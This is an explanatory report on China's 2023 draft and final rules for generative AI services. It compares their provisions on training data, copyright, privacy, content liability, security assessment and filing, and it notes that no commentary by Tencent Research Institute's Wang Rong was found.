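# Wang Rong and China's 2023 rules for generative AI services

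## Wang Rong, the Tencent Research Institute and the two texts of 2023

Wang Rong (王融) works on Chinese data and AI regulation at the Tencent Research Institute, the policy research arm of the internet company Tencent. In 2023 China adopted its first rules specifically for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft for public comment on 11 April (the Draft Measures). The CAC and six other government bodies published the final text (the Interim Measures) on 13 July, and it has been in force since 15 August 2023. Most of the duties fall on companies, including Tencent, that offer such services to the public in mainland China.

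Web searches for 王融 and "Wang Rong" found no article, interview or talk in which Wang Rong comments on either version, and no page describing Wang Rong's post, career or publications. The searches did not cover the institute's public account or the CAC's expert commentaries, so Wang Rong may have commented there.

### The institute and its owner

The people who run the Tencent Research Institute also hold senior posts at Tencent. Its chairman, Guo Kaitian, is a Tencent senior vice president who has overseen the company's public policy and legal affairs since 2007 and led the institute's formation, according to the university biography HKUST's *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. Its dean, Si Xiao, is a Tencent vice president whose job includes the company's policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and new technology, according to CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). The author blurb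 in Porchlight Books' *Caict* describes the institute as a "public strategy research unit of Tencent" that draws on the company's products, experience and data.

Law is one of the Tencent Research Institute's three declared fields, along with digital society and the industrial economy. The institute has a continuing interest in data law, and its *因时制宜,面向未来* (2024) deals with China's mechanisms for cross-border data transfers.

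Tencent also builds its own models. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* lists the company's Hunyuan Assistant among China's generative AI products for the public, alongside those of Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime. The institute's dean, Si (2024), took Hunyuan as the main example of Chinese innovation in large models in *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践*, which gives the institute as the author's affiliation. In June 2026 Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also headed Hunyuan, according to Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). By February 2023, before any draft of the rules appeared, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, off their platforms.

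Tencent therefore had a commercial interest in how strict the rules turned out. This is relevant to anything the institute wrote about them, but it doesn't refute an argument about a legal text, which anyone can check against the text.

### From draft to final text

The CAC already had rules on recommendation algorithms, and in November 2022 it had issued rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for using AI to make or alter text, images, sound and video. The deep synthesis rules took effect on 10 January 2023, three months before the new draft. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, found that they covered almost exactly the same applications as the draft. Sheehan's explanation is that the CAC had written the earlier rules with deepfakes (convincing fake images and recordings of real people) in mind.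 Those rules included text, but the CAC had not designed them for chatbots with tens of millions of users. After ChatGPT, Chinese companies raced to build competitors and the CAC hurried out rules better suited to text.

China could move fast because it regulates AI one application at a time and reuses its tools from one set of rules to the next. Sheehan contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, a single law for most uses of the technology. The drawback of the Chinese method is that regulators must write new rules whenever the technology develops in a new direction.

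The whole process took about four months.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 April | The CAC publishes the Draft Measures, in 21 articles |
| 10 May | The comment period ends |
| 23 May | A CAC office meeting approves the Interim Measures |
| 10 July | Date of the order that issues them |
| 13 July | Publication, in 24 articles |
| 15 August | Entry into force |

The dates from 23 May on, except the day of publication, come from the order at the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the official Chinese text of the Interim Measures. The CAC's meeting approved the measures only 13 days after comments closed, a short time to consider public comments on a new technology. Seven more weeks passed before publication. The order lists six other bodies that agreed to the text but doesn't say when they agreed, so the order alone doesn't show how much of the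 rewriting came before the May meeting and how much, if any, came after.

Those six bodies are the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the broadcasting regulator, the police ministry, and the ministries for education, for science and technology, and for industry and information technology. The CAC had issued the draft alone. After the comment period, Sun and Zeng (2023) wrote in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* that promoting AI was the job of other authorities, naming the science and industry ministries. They predicted that competition and coordination among these agencies, along with the CAC, would shape the rules. Both ministries then joined in issuing the final text.

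Commentators in China and abroad responded quickly to each version. In a China Daily opinion piece, an associate professor of law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law called for a final version with lower legal and operating costs for the industry. On the day the final version came out, Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, judged it much more supportive than people had expected. Cai (2023) reached a similar view in *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a law firm's side-by-side comparison of the two texts, and described the measures as China's first dedicated regulation of generative AI services.

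### A rule below the statutes

The Interim Measures are a departmental rule (部门规章). China's Legislation Law ranks legal texts by the body that issues them. Statutes come from the National People's Congress, the legislature, or its Standing Committee. Below them are the administrative regulations of the State Council, the central government, followed by the departmental rules of ministries and other central agencies. A departmental rule must implement a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, an agency cannot use a departmental rule to create new duties or reduce anyone's rights.

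For this reason, the statutes cited in Article 1 matter. The draft cited three: the Cybersecurity Law, which governs the running and security of networks; the Data Security Law, which covers data handling in general; and the Personal Information Protection Law, China's general privacy statute. The final text adds the Science and Technology Progress Law, which mainly supports research and innovation. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) treats the addition as a new higher-ranking legal basis, though it places it in Article 3 rather than Article 1. Jia and Wang read it as a sign that the government wanted to balance development with security. The practical effect is probably modest, since a company must still look to the privacy statute for its duties on personal data, as it would have under the draft.

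The measures' low rank is clearest in the penalties, because anything heavier than a suspension of service must come from a higher-ranking law or regulation. Under Article 21, the authorities punish violations according to the four statutes and other laws and administrative regulations. If none of those provides a penalty, the authorities apply the measures' own sanctions, which are a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the violation by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

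The rest of the document defers to other laws in the same way. Providers must process training data "in accordance with law", and the same phrase qualifies their responsibility for content and their duty to protect what users type in. Providers also need any licence that a statute or administrative regulation requires. Separate state rules on news publishing, film and television, and literary and artistic creation take priority in those fields. Because many of the 24 articles refer to other laws, a lawyer advising a company in 2023 had to consult those laws too.

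China had no general AI statute when the CAC wrote the Interim Measures, and it still had none three years later. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported for July 2026 that the planning agency wanted to speed up work on an AI law. In the same month the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on mobile phones had completed their filing. The word "interim" (暂行) was not in the draft's title, but the measures' interim status has so far lasted about three years.

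### Who and what the rules cover

Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines generative AI technology as models and related techniques that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. A provider is an organisation or individual that uses this technology to offer a generative AI service, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. A user is an organisation or individual that uses such a service to generate content.

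Jia and Wang note that a chapter of definitions is rare in Chinese regulations and that the draft had none. The draft instead defined its main terms in the running text. Sun and Zeng cite its Article 5, which already counted companies that offer a programming interface as providers, and its description of generative AI as technology that generates content from algorithms, models or rules. Read literally, "rules" could have covered old-fashioned software that fills in templates, but the final definition keeps only models.

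The draft's scope caused more trouble, partly because of translation. In the widely circulated English version, Article 2 applied the measures to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to the provision of services to the public. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thought it would be ambitious and unusual to hold researchers to such standards, and pointed out that the remaining articles dealt only with providers. Sun and Zeng answered that the translation was misleading. They read the Chinese text as requiring service to the public in every case, so research alone would not be covered. PwC's Chinese summary of the draft likewise applies the measures to whoever develops or uses generative AI products to provide services to the public in China.

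Their reading was the better one, and the final text removes the doubt. The measures apply to services for the public within mainland China, and Article 2 expressly exempts companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or apply the technology without offering a service to the public. A bank that uses a model only for its own staff is therefore outside the rules, as is a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it.

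But neither version defines "the public" (公众). Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, of the law firm Covington & Burling, asked in the DigiChina forum whether the word meant only consumers, which would leave out services sold to businesses. Sun and Zeng listed more doubtful cases, including a service open only to certain public institutions, a product that a company tailors to each client from one common model, and an open-source model that anyone can download and install. The exemption in Article 2 doesn't settle any of these cases. Article 22 helps a little, because it includes organisations as well as individuals among users. That makes it hard to argue that a service falls outside the measures merely because its customers are companies, but it doesn't show how many customers a service must have, or how openly it must be offered, to count as serving the public.

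The rules also cover services offered to the Chinese public from abroad. If such a service breaks them, Article 20 directs the CAC to have the relevant bodies take technical and other measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it. Foreign investors in generative AI services must also comply with China's foreign investment laws.

A few more terms recur in the legal debate. Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Both versions cover two stages of training: pre-training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of general material, and "optimisation training", in which it is later adjusted on narrower material. Engineers usually call the second stage fine-tuning, and Sun and Zeng point out that "optimisation training" is an odd name for it. Content producer responsibility means that a provider answers for its model's output as though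 the provider had produced it.

Under the final text, providers of services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment, which reviews the risks that the service poses, and algorithm filing, in which they register the algorithm and some basic details with the CAC. The CAC created the filing system for recommendation algorithms and then used it again for deep synthesis. Article 3 commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" regulation (包容审慎) of generative AI services, the official phrase for giving a new industry room to grow while keeping watch on its risks. It also calls for regulation by category and grade, so that different kinds of service can face different demands, and Article 16 leaves the detailed rules for this to the responsible departments.

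## What the rules require of training data

Article 7 sets three requirements for training data in both versions. The data must come from a lawful source. Their use must not infringe copyright or other intellectual property, or anyone's rights over personal information. The provider also has a duty concerning the data's quality, which both versions describe as truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

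Data can meet one of these demands and fail another. A firm that buys a photo archive from its owner has a lawful source, but the people in the photos may not have agreed to the use of their faces in training data. An accurate newspaper report can still be under copyright. An astrology manual from the 1850s contains false predictions, though it is out of copyright and easy to obtain lawfully.

### Article 7 in the two versions

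The table paraphrases the Chinese wording, which Cai sets side by side.

| Subject | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | The provider is responsible for the lawfulness of the sources of pre-training and tuning data | The provider must process training data in accordance with law |
| Source | Covered by the general duty | The provider must use data and base models with lawful sources |
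| Intellectual property | The data must contain nothing that infringes intellectual property | The provider must not infringe intellectual property rights that others lawfully hold |
| Personal information | Consent, or another ground in a statute or administrative regulation | The same |
| Quality | The provider must be able to guarantee the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | The provider must take effective measures to improve quality and increase these four properties |
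| Other rules | The Cybersecurity Law and other laws, plus further CAC requirements | The three data and privacy statutes and other laws, plus the requirements of all the responsible authorities |

The quality clause changed most. Under the draft, a provider with false material in its training data would have broken the rule, however careful it had been. Under the final text, it has to show that it took measures that worked to some degree. This is still a binding duty, since the word "must" (应当) applies to the whole list, and a filter that caught nothing would be unlikely to count as an effective measure.

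The other clauses did not soften in the same way. The consent clause is the same in substance, and the ban on infringing intellectual property still has no exception for a provider that did its best. However, compliance with that ban now depends on whether the provider infringed a right, rather than on what the dataset contained, and Chinese copyright law is unsettled on that question. The source clause now also covers base models, the general models on which other firms build their products.

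### Lawful source

Neither version defines a lawful source. Scraping, which means copying text from public websites with automated software, is the hard case because anyone can read the pages but their owners may object to bulk copying. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, a law firm's guide to AI disputes, warn that large-scale scraping without permission can amount to unfair competition if the result substantially replaces the original platform's service, disrupts competition or takes a free ride on the platform's data.

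A national standard on training data, in force since 1 November 2025, gives more practical guidance. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration (2025) issued it as *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (GB/T 45652). The prefix GB/T marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not binding in itself. A provider that follows it records the web address of each online source, keeps the contract or licence for data from other organisations, and complies with the licences of open-source datasets. When it collects data itself, it does not take anything that others have clearly put off limits.

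Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, authorities inspecting a provider can require it to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and its labelling rules. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Article 17 of the draft had also listed the data's quality, and had described all this as information that could affect users' trust and choices.

### Copyright

China's Copyright Law has no provision on training AI models. In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (October 2026), the lawyer Zeng Lin explained that the Interim Measures, as a departmental rule, set duties towards regulators. A court may cite them when deciding how much care a provider owed or what the industry standard was, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a work or whether training infringed copyright. Zeng expects a revised Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding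 cases to settle those questions.

Until then, training on unlicensed works is risky. Training involves loading works, analysing them and storing them on servers, and Ye and colleagues think a court would very likely treat this as infringing the right of reproduction. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, point out that China has no clear general exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. They advise against assuming that training is exempt.

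Some scholars want to change this. *生成式人工智能语料训练的知识产权监管制度* (Jiang Jieru and Lin He, 2025) proposes a flexible "fair use" rule for generative AI, along with standard sharing licences that would save firms the cost of negotiating permission work by work. *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (Lin Tao, 2025) goes further and recommends an intellectual property exemption, as part of an approach that is lenient about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out. By contrast, Procuratorate Daily's reporter found that some publishers print notices on copyright pages forbidding the use of their books for AI training.

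For now, providers manage the problem under the 2025 standard by appointing someone responsible for intellectual property, opening a complaints channel and, before training, leaving out data in which they find an infringement. An assessor then checks a sample of at least 1,000 items. A companion standard on the basic safety of generative AI services contains stricter good practice, such as procedures to keep out copyrighted works and personally identifiable information unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

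### Personal information

The rules allow personal information to be used in training with the person's consent or in other circumstances set out in statutes, which brings in the rest of China's privacy law. For web data, the most important ground other than consent is the one that lets a company process information a person has already made public, within a "reasonable scope". *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制* argues that large language models fit badly with both grounds. Developers do not understand the workings of a model well enough to give the explanation that informed consent requires, and a reasonable scope is equally hard to define for a model that people may use for almost anything.

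Zhang Xinbao (2024), in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, would solve this by reading the privacy statute loosely at the training stage. Providers could use public information under a broad reading of the purpose for which someone published it. They would still need consent for private information, though with looser rules on notice and on later changes of purpose. Zhang would also let a provider defend against a damages claim by showing that it had met the regulators' requirements. If courts accepted that defence, an injured person's compensation could depend on a standard written for inspections.

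The authorities enforce the privacy rules against firms that supply training data. According to Procuratorate Daily, police found during an operation in September 2025 that a training-data company had processed faces and other sensitive biometric data without the required privacy impact assessment. The local police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the practice.

### Could a provider have guaranteed its data?

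The industry's main objection to the draft was to its quality clause. Sun and Zeng report that company representatives and lawyers in China questioned whether anyone could ensure the authenticity of training data, given that developers use open web text and synthetic data (material generated by another model). The argument is that a capable model needs more text than developers can get without the open web, and that no provider could comply with the clause because nobody can verify all of that text.

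The claim about verification is right, and the 2025 standard reflects it. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard (Tencent did not), and it does not require anyone to read all the data. The provider runs all the data through filters such as keyword lists and classifiers. An assessor then draws at least 4,000 items for people to check, and at least 96% of them must be free of safety risks, so a sample of 4,000 can include at most 160 items that fail. Automated tools also check at least 10% of the whole collection, and at least 98% of those items must be free of safety risks.

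The step from "cannot verify" to "cannot guarantee" is weaker. Manufacturers guarantee goods they have not inspected individually and pay when one is faulty, and the CAC could have meant that kind of guarantee. But any large collection of web pages contains false statements, so every provider would have been in breach on the day it launched, and the regulator could have chosen whom to punish.

The draft also did not explain what truth means for different kinds of text. A novel isn't true, and a diverse set of political opinions contains claims that contradict one another, so without such an explanation even a provider with only a hundred documents could not guarantee both truth and diversity. Some other requirements were more realistic. Article 8 required only spot checks of the labels that people attach to training data, and Article 4 required only "measures" to prevent discrimination in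 the choice of data.

The premise about the open web holds less well than it did in 2023. Yao Yi'an's *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that suitable public text will be nearly exhausted sometime between 2026 and 2032. Chinese developers are turning to data that they buy or generate, according to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). This shift helps with lawful sourcing, because a seller can supply a contract and records, which are missing for an anonymous web page. It does less to make the data accurate, since purchased data also come in bulk and synthetic data can repeat the errors of the model that produced them. The standard therefore has providers assess that risk separately.

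One reply to the industry is that other people bear the consequences when a provider fails to check its data. Ye Xiongbiao's *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护* (2025) argues that existing rules already fail to give people reasonable protection, and that the state should compel developers and providers to control the risks of their data processing. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the softer quality clause, because that change exposes people about whom the training data contain falsehoods. Authors and data subjects may also have lost some protection, but through other changes to Article 7. The provider no longer has a general responsibility for the sources of pre-training data, and the final text forbids the provider to infringe intellectual property, whereas the draft barred infringing content from the data. The duty to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information did not change.

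The reply is stronger on enforcement. An author cannot look inside a training set to see whether a book is there, and has no guarantee of learning what a provider tells inspectors under Article 19. The standard doesn't fill the gap on truth either. Providers must assess whether data are authentic and check tuning data for mistakes, but the standard sets no numerical threshold for passing. Its numerical limits apply to illegal and harmful material, mainly a list of 29 safety risks. The best-known limit bars any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. This limit comes from an earlier draft standard, which Jiang described as a blacklist system in *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models*.

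### Tuning a model with an undisclosed training set

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published for anyone to use) from a developer that never disclosed the training data. The company tunes the model on 50,000 of its own customer-service conversations and offers the resulting chatbot to the public in China.

Under the draft, the company would have answered for the lawfulness of the pre-training data as well as its own conversations. It would also have had to guarantee the truth of text it had never seen, and to describe that text if the CAC demanded it. On a literal reading, it should have chosen a different model. Sun and Zeng explain that information about training data is often missing because cleaning a dataset for release takes a lot of work, some datasets contain users' private information, and open models pass through chains of contributors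 who each modify the last version. They concluded that firms using these models would find several of the draft's duties difficult or impossible to fulfil.

The final text is more favourable to the company because its duties now concern the training data processing that it carries out, and it has processed only the 50,000 conversations. It needs consent or another legal ground for the personal information in them, and it must take effective measures to improve their quality. The 2025 standard is stricter on one point, because any personal information left in tuning data after filtering should have the person's authorisation. Removing the customers' names and details would be the simplest course.

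The meaning of the new wording on base models is less certain. On a narrow reading, a model has a lawful source if the company obtained it lawfully, for example from the developer under a licence that allows commercial use. A broad reading would also require the developer to have trained the model on lawful data, which would bring back most of the draft's burden. The narrow reading fits the grammar better, since "lawful source" describes the model rather than its training data. It also fits the removal of the provider's general responsibility for pre-training data. Still, an inspector could ask about the original training set under Article 19, and the company could offer only the licence and the developer's public documents.

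### The data-rules draft of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, the government body that promotes the use of data in the economy, published draft opinions on data rules for AI, *关于完善数据规则 赋能人工智能创新发展的若干意见*. Comments close on 6 December. The draft contains twelve measures. Its provisions on training are more permissive and more specific than Article 7.

Its starting point is that whoever holds the right to use a set of data may train AI on it. That right can come from collecting or generating the data, from deriving new data from old, or from a contract. Businesses may train on data they lawfully collect in their operations, which would include the customer-service conversations in the example above. If a contract for data doesn't specify a purpose, the buyer may train on the data or pass them on to others for training. A contractor that processes data for a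 client needs the client's explicit authorisation to do either.

The draft also encourages companies to register their rights in data. A registration certificate would become an important factor in deciding whether a buyer had taken reasonable care, and could reduce or remove the buyer's liability. A company that learns after building a model that some of the data broke the rules could keep its rights in the model once it had accepted its legal liability, unless the law provides otherwise. This may be the most valuable sentence in the draft for developers, because removing particular data from a trained model is difficult and retraining is expensive.

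Rights holders get less from the draft, which supports paying for data and suggests that AI companies offer creators something in return, such as free high-quality creative tools, but does not make payment a condition of training. The draft also leaves the copyright question unanswered, since its permissions to train generally apply only where the use doesn't infringe others' lawful rights. The Copyright Law doesn't settle whether training on an unlicensed book infringes the author's rights, and opinions from an administrative agency cannot amend a statute. The privacy statute also remains in force, so a company that buys registered data still needs a legal ground for using any personal information in it.

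## Responsibility for generated content, security assessment and filing

A model trained on lawful and carefully filtered data can still produce false or forbidden text, so both versions also regulate output. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes a provider responsible as an "online information content producer" (网络信息内容生产者). The term comes from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, which give producers, platforms and users different duties.

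Under those rules, a producer is a person or organisation that creates, copies or publishes online content. It must not produce illegal material, such as content that endangers national security, and it must take steps against merely "bad" material, such as vulgarity. A platform distributes what other people write, so its duties are about management. They include registering users, reviewing posts and comments, monitoring pages and dealing with rumours, according to the law firm Zhong Lun (2024).

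A newspaper that publishes a false story on its website is responsible for it as the producer. If a reader posts the same story on a forum, the reader is the producer, and the forum is responsible for how it checked posts and what it did once it knew.

### Why a chatbot fits neither role

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng consider a chatbot company's link to the content less direct than that of a producer under the 2019 rules, because the user's prompt sets off the reply and the company doesn't see it before the user does. A newspaper editor, by contrast, can read an article before publication. The company resembles a producer in that the words come from its own system, but it is doubtful whether it "publishes" a reply that only one person reads.

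Treating the company as only a platform creates a different problem, because a chatbot's answers would then have no producer. A forum's operator can point to the person who wrote a post, but someone who asks a chatbot a question hasn't written the answer.

Zhong Lun concluded that ChatGPT plays both roles and that its operator should take both kinds of precaution. Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, objects in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* that China's rules on AI don't clearly separate supplying content from supplying a service, which leaves courts unsure which liability rules to use. For copyright, Xiong would treat AI platforms as service providers and extend to them the "safe harbour" rules, which can protect a service that acts properly on notices of infringement. If a particular prompt reliably reproduced infringing content, the necessary action could include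 changing the model's parameters.

In the final text, Article 9 makes the provider a producer, but its duty under Article 14 to remove illegal content begins when it discovers the content, as a forum's duty would. The draft had made providers responsible as producers of "generated content", a new term it didn't define. By switching to the 2019 term and adding "in accordance with law", the CAC at least told companies where to look for their duties.

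Neither the draft nor the final version divides responsibility between a company that builds a model and another that puts it in an app. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* reports that Tian Ye of Tianjin University's law school objected to this in the draft and wanted separate categories for technology and content providers. The final definition still covers both companies. They can share the cost by contract, and Article 9 also requires a service agreement between a provider and its registered users. Sun and Zeng point out that a provider can't use that agreement to pass all its liability to users.

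### Content duties in the two versions

The table paraphrases the articles from Cai's comparison.

| Subject | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Output must reflect core socialist values and contain none of the listed material, including false information and anything that might disrupt economic or social order | Providers and users must uphold core socialist values and must not generate the listed material, including "false and harmful information" and other content that statutes or administrative regulations prohibit |
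| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate, and the provider must take measures to prevent false information | The provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable |
| After a violation | The provider must filter the output and, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again by retraining or similar means | The provider must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the problem by retraining or similar means, and report it to the authorities |
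| Injury to reputation | The provider must stop the output once it knows of the injury, and prevent further harm | The provider must not infringe anyone's reputation, and must handle complaints from the public |

The final ban on prohibited content is stricter than the draft's in some ways. The CAC removed the vague reference to economic and social order, but it added content that damages the country's image or endangers its security and interests. The ban also binds users, whom the draft's list did not mention. The Chinese phrase for "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息) could mean information that is both false and harmful, or information that is either. The first reading makes more sense, because the second would ban every false statement and leave little purpose for the milder accuracy clause.

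Like the clause on training data, that clause changed from requiring a guaranteed result to requiring an effort. China Policy reports that several groups of experts had asked the CAC to change or delete the draft's truthfulness requirements. Zan Lingxiao, of a district prosecutor's office, argued that the law should forbid people to spread misinformation with AI instead of requiring the output to be true. Fang Binxing, an engineer known as the father of China's internet filtering system, worried instead that AI content could manipulate users and threaten the state.

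The final rules dropped the draft's three-month deadline but still mention retraining. Sun and Zeng write that Article 14 "merely" requires a provider to stop generating and transmitting illegal content and to remove it. However, the article also requires the provider to correct the problem through "measures such as" retraining. A provider can choose another remedy if it works, but one that deletes a single reply and leaves the fault in place has not fully complied. Article 14 also applies only to illegal content, while the draft's deadline applied to any output that broke the rules, including an innocent mistake.

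### A false accusation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a real dentist in Chengdu, and it replies that a court convicted the dentist of insurance fraud in 2019, though no such case exists.

Under the draft, the provider would have broken the accuracy rule as soon as the reply appeared, and it would have been responsible for the accusation as its producer. When the dentist complained, the provider would have had to stop the output. It would then have had three months to stop the model from repeating the accusation.

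A filter on the dentist's name could work within a day, but it would also block true answers about the dentist and about anyone with the same name. Retraining is less crude but also less reliable, because the model may still repeat the claim when someone words the question differently. A company that only rents access to another firm's model might be unable to retrain it. The time limit was therefore less of a problem than the demand for a guaranteed result.

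Under the final text, a provider that took effective measures to improve accuracy is not in breach because of the mistake alone. But Article 4 forbids infringing another person's reputation and makes no express exception for accidents. The dentist can use the complaints channel that Article 15 requires, and can ask the provider to correct or delete personal information under Article 11.

The provider must also follow the removal procedure in Article 14 if the accusation is "illegal content", a term the measures don't define. Sun and Zeng think it probably means content that statutes and administrative regulations prohibit. An invented conviction should qualify, since the Civil Code forbids defamation. A provider might argue that a machine's error is not defamation while nobody at the company knows about it, but that argument is much weaker once the dentist has complained. Article 14 would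 then require the provider to stop the output, remove it, correct the fault and report the matter to the authorities. The draft did not include the duty to report.

The final text protects the dentist better than Zan's proposal, which is aimed only at misuse of the chatbot. If the user asked an honest question and told nobody the answer, nobody misused it, and under the proposal the dentist would have no one to complain about. The draft's explicit duty to stop injurious output would have protected the dentist best, because it applied as soon as the provider knew about the output and did not depend on the meaning of "illegal".

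Neither text provides for compensation. A court would apply the Civil Code and decide whether the company was at fault and whether a reply that one user read had lowered the dentist's standing in society. Chinese scholars are still working on the subject. The March 2026 issue of the law journal Caijing Faxue opened with an article by Cheng Xiao on liability when generative AI harms a reputation.

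### Which services need an assessment

Article 6 of the draft required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering a service to the public. The assessment fell under rules for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity", and the filing fell under the rules on recommendation algorithms. The draft thus treated every public generative AI service as able to shape opinion or mobilise people, including one that only removed backgrounds from photographs.

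Seven Chinese scholars proposed deleting this provision and requiring an assessment only from services that had those properties. Sun and Zeng reported the proposal in their commentary on the draft, without naming the seven. Article 17 of the final text adopts the same limit. This doesn't prove the scholars persuaded the CAC, since companies and other experts were also pressing for changes. Sun and Zeng think feedback from industry and lawyers probably explains several revisions, and name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies that took part.

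The scholars' argument works well for narrow tools. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which can discuss politics with millions of people even if it is sold as a homework aid. The 2018 assessment rules list forums, blogs, group chats, short video and live streaming, and then a general category for other services that give the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise it. A private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously match the listed services, but the general category is broad. This question did not arise under the draft, which covered every provider. Under the final text, a cautious company may file even when it doubts that it must. Sun and Zeng suspected that some of the first eleven companies to complete filing, by 4 September 2023, had done so voluntarily.

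According to China Policy, Wang Ran (王燃) of Tianjin University, who is not Wang Rong, doubted that the draft was needed, given its overlap with the older rules. This criticism was fair with respect to filing, but the CAC has since added another procedure for generative AI.

### How filing works in 2026

There are now two routes, which the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) sets out in a notice of 20 November. A service completes filing (备案) with the national CAC. An app or feature that directly calls a model already on file, through a programming interface or otherwise, needs only registration (登记) with a local CAC office. A provider of a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people goes through these steps:

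1. It works out which route applies. A company that has tuned someone else's model probably needs a full filing, because it no longer uses the filed model as it stands.
2. For a full filing, it assesses the service's safety and writes a report.
3. It applies through the CAC office for its region. For a full filing, local offices typically ask for the safety report, the user agreement, the data-labelling rules, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
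4. The local office completes a registration itself. A full filing goes on to the national CAC, which publishes the new entries in periodic notices.
5. Once the product is live, the provider displays the name of the model and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

The second step is the most technical. China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft of basic security requirements soon after the Interim Measures took effect. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the draft as covering training data, models, security measures and assessment, and helping to put the Interim Measures into practice. The committee issued the final version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024.

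Under that document, testers asked the model at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The second sample included questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by having its chatbot avoid politics. The tests covered safety risks more than general accuracy, but a standard that allowed 10% of answers to be unacceptable was far looser than the draft's demand that all output be true.

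By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or features had completed registration, according to the CAC. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registrations therefore more than doubled in ten months. In September and October there were 224 new registrations and 133 new filings, so most new entries were products built directly on models already on file with the CAC.

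### Where practice goes beyond the text

Article 17 doesn't mention a filing for the generative AI service as a whole, or a lighter registration for apps that call a filed model. Both come from administrative practice, although the CAC cites the Interim Measures as the basis for the service filing, and the safety report loosely connects that filing to the assessment in Article 17. The duty to display the model's name also comes from administrative practice, but the rules on recommendation algorithms already required companies to show their algorithm filing numbers.

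The timing also differs. The final text dropped the draft's requirement to act "before" offering a service, and the recommendation rules let providers file an algorithm up to ten working days after launch. In practice, the service filing works much more like a licence, although the measures leave licensing to higher-ranking law. Sun and Zeng cite a report that described the first eleven companies to complete their filings as having "received approval" to offer their services to the public.

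App stores can also cut developers off from their customers, whether or not Article 17 covers their apps. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the law firm Han Kun report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps. The store told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

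The filing system now also covers new kinds of product. The latest batch in the CAC's notice includes three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship or conversation, a type of service that has had its own rules since July 2026. That month the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the two registers at the end of October, but the figure covers all kinds of violation, not only missing filings.

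## How the final text weighs development against safety

Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The Chinese word 安全 means both security and safety, so the phrase can refer to political stability, product safety or the protection of personal data.

The formula mainly requires regulators to consider both development and safety. An official who wants a new test before launch should be able to name the risk it addresses, and should prefer the less burdensome of two measures that protect people equally well. An official also cannot drop a check merely because the industry is growing.

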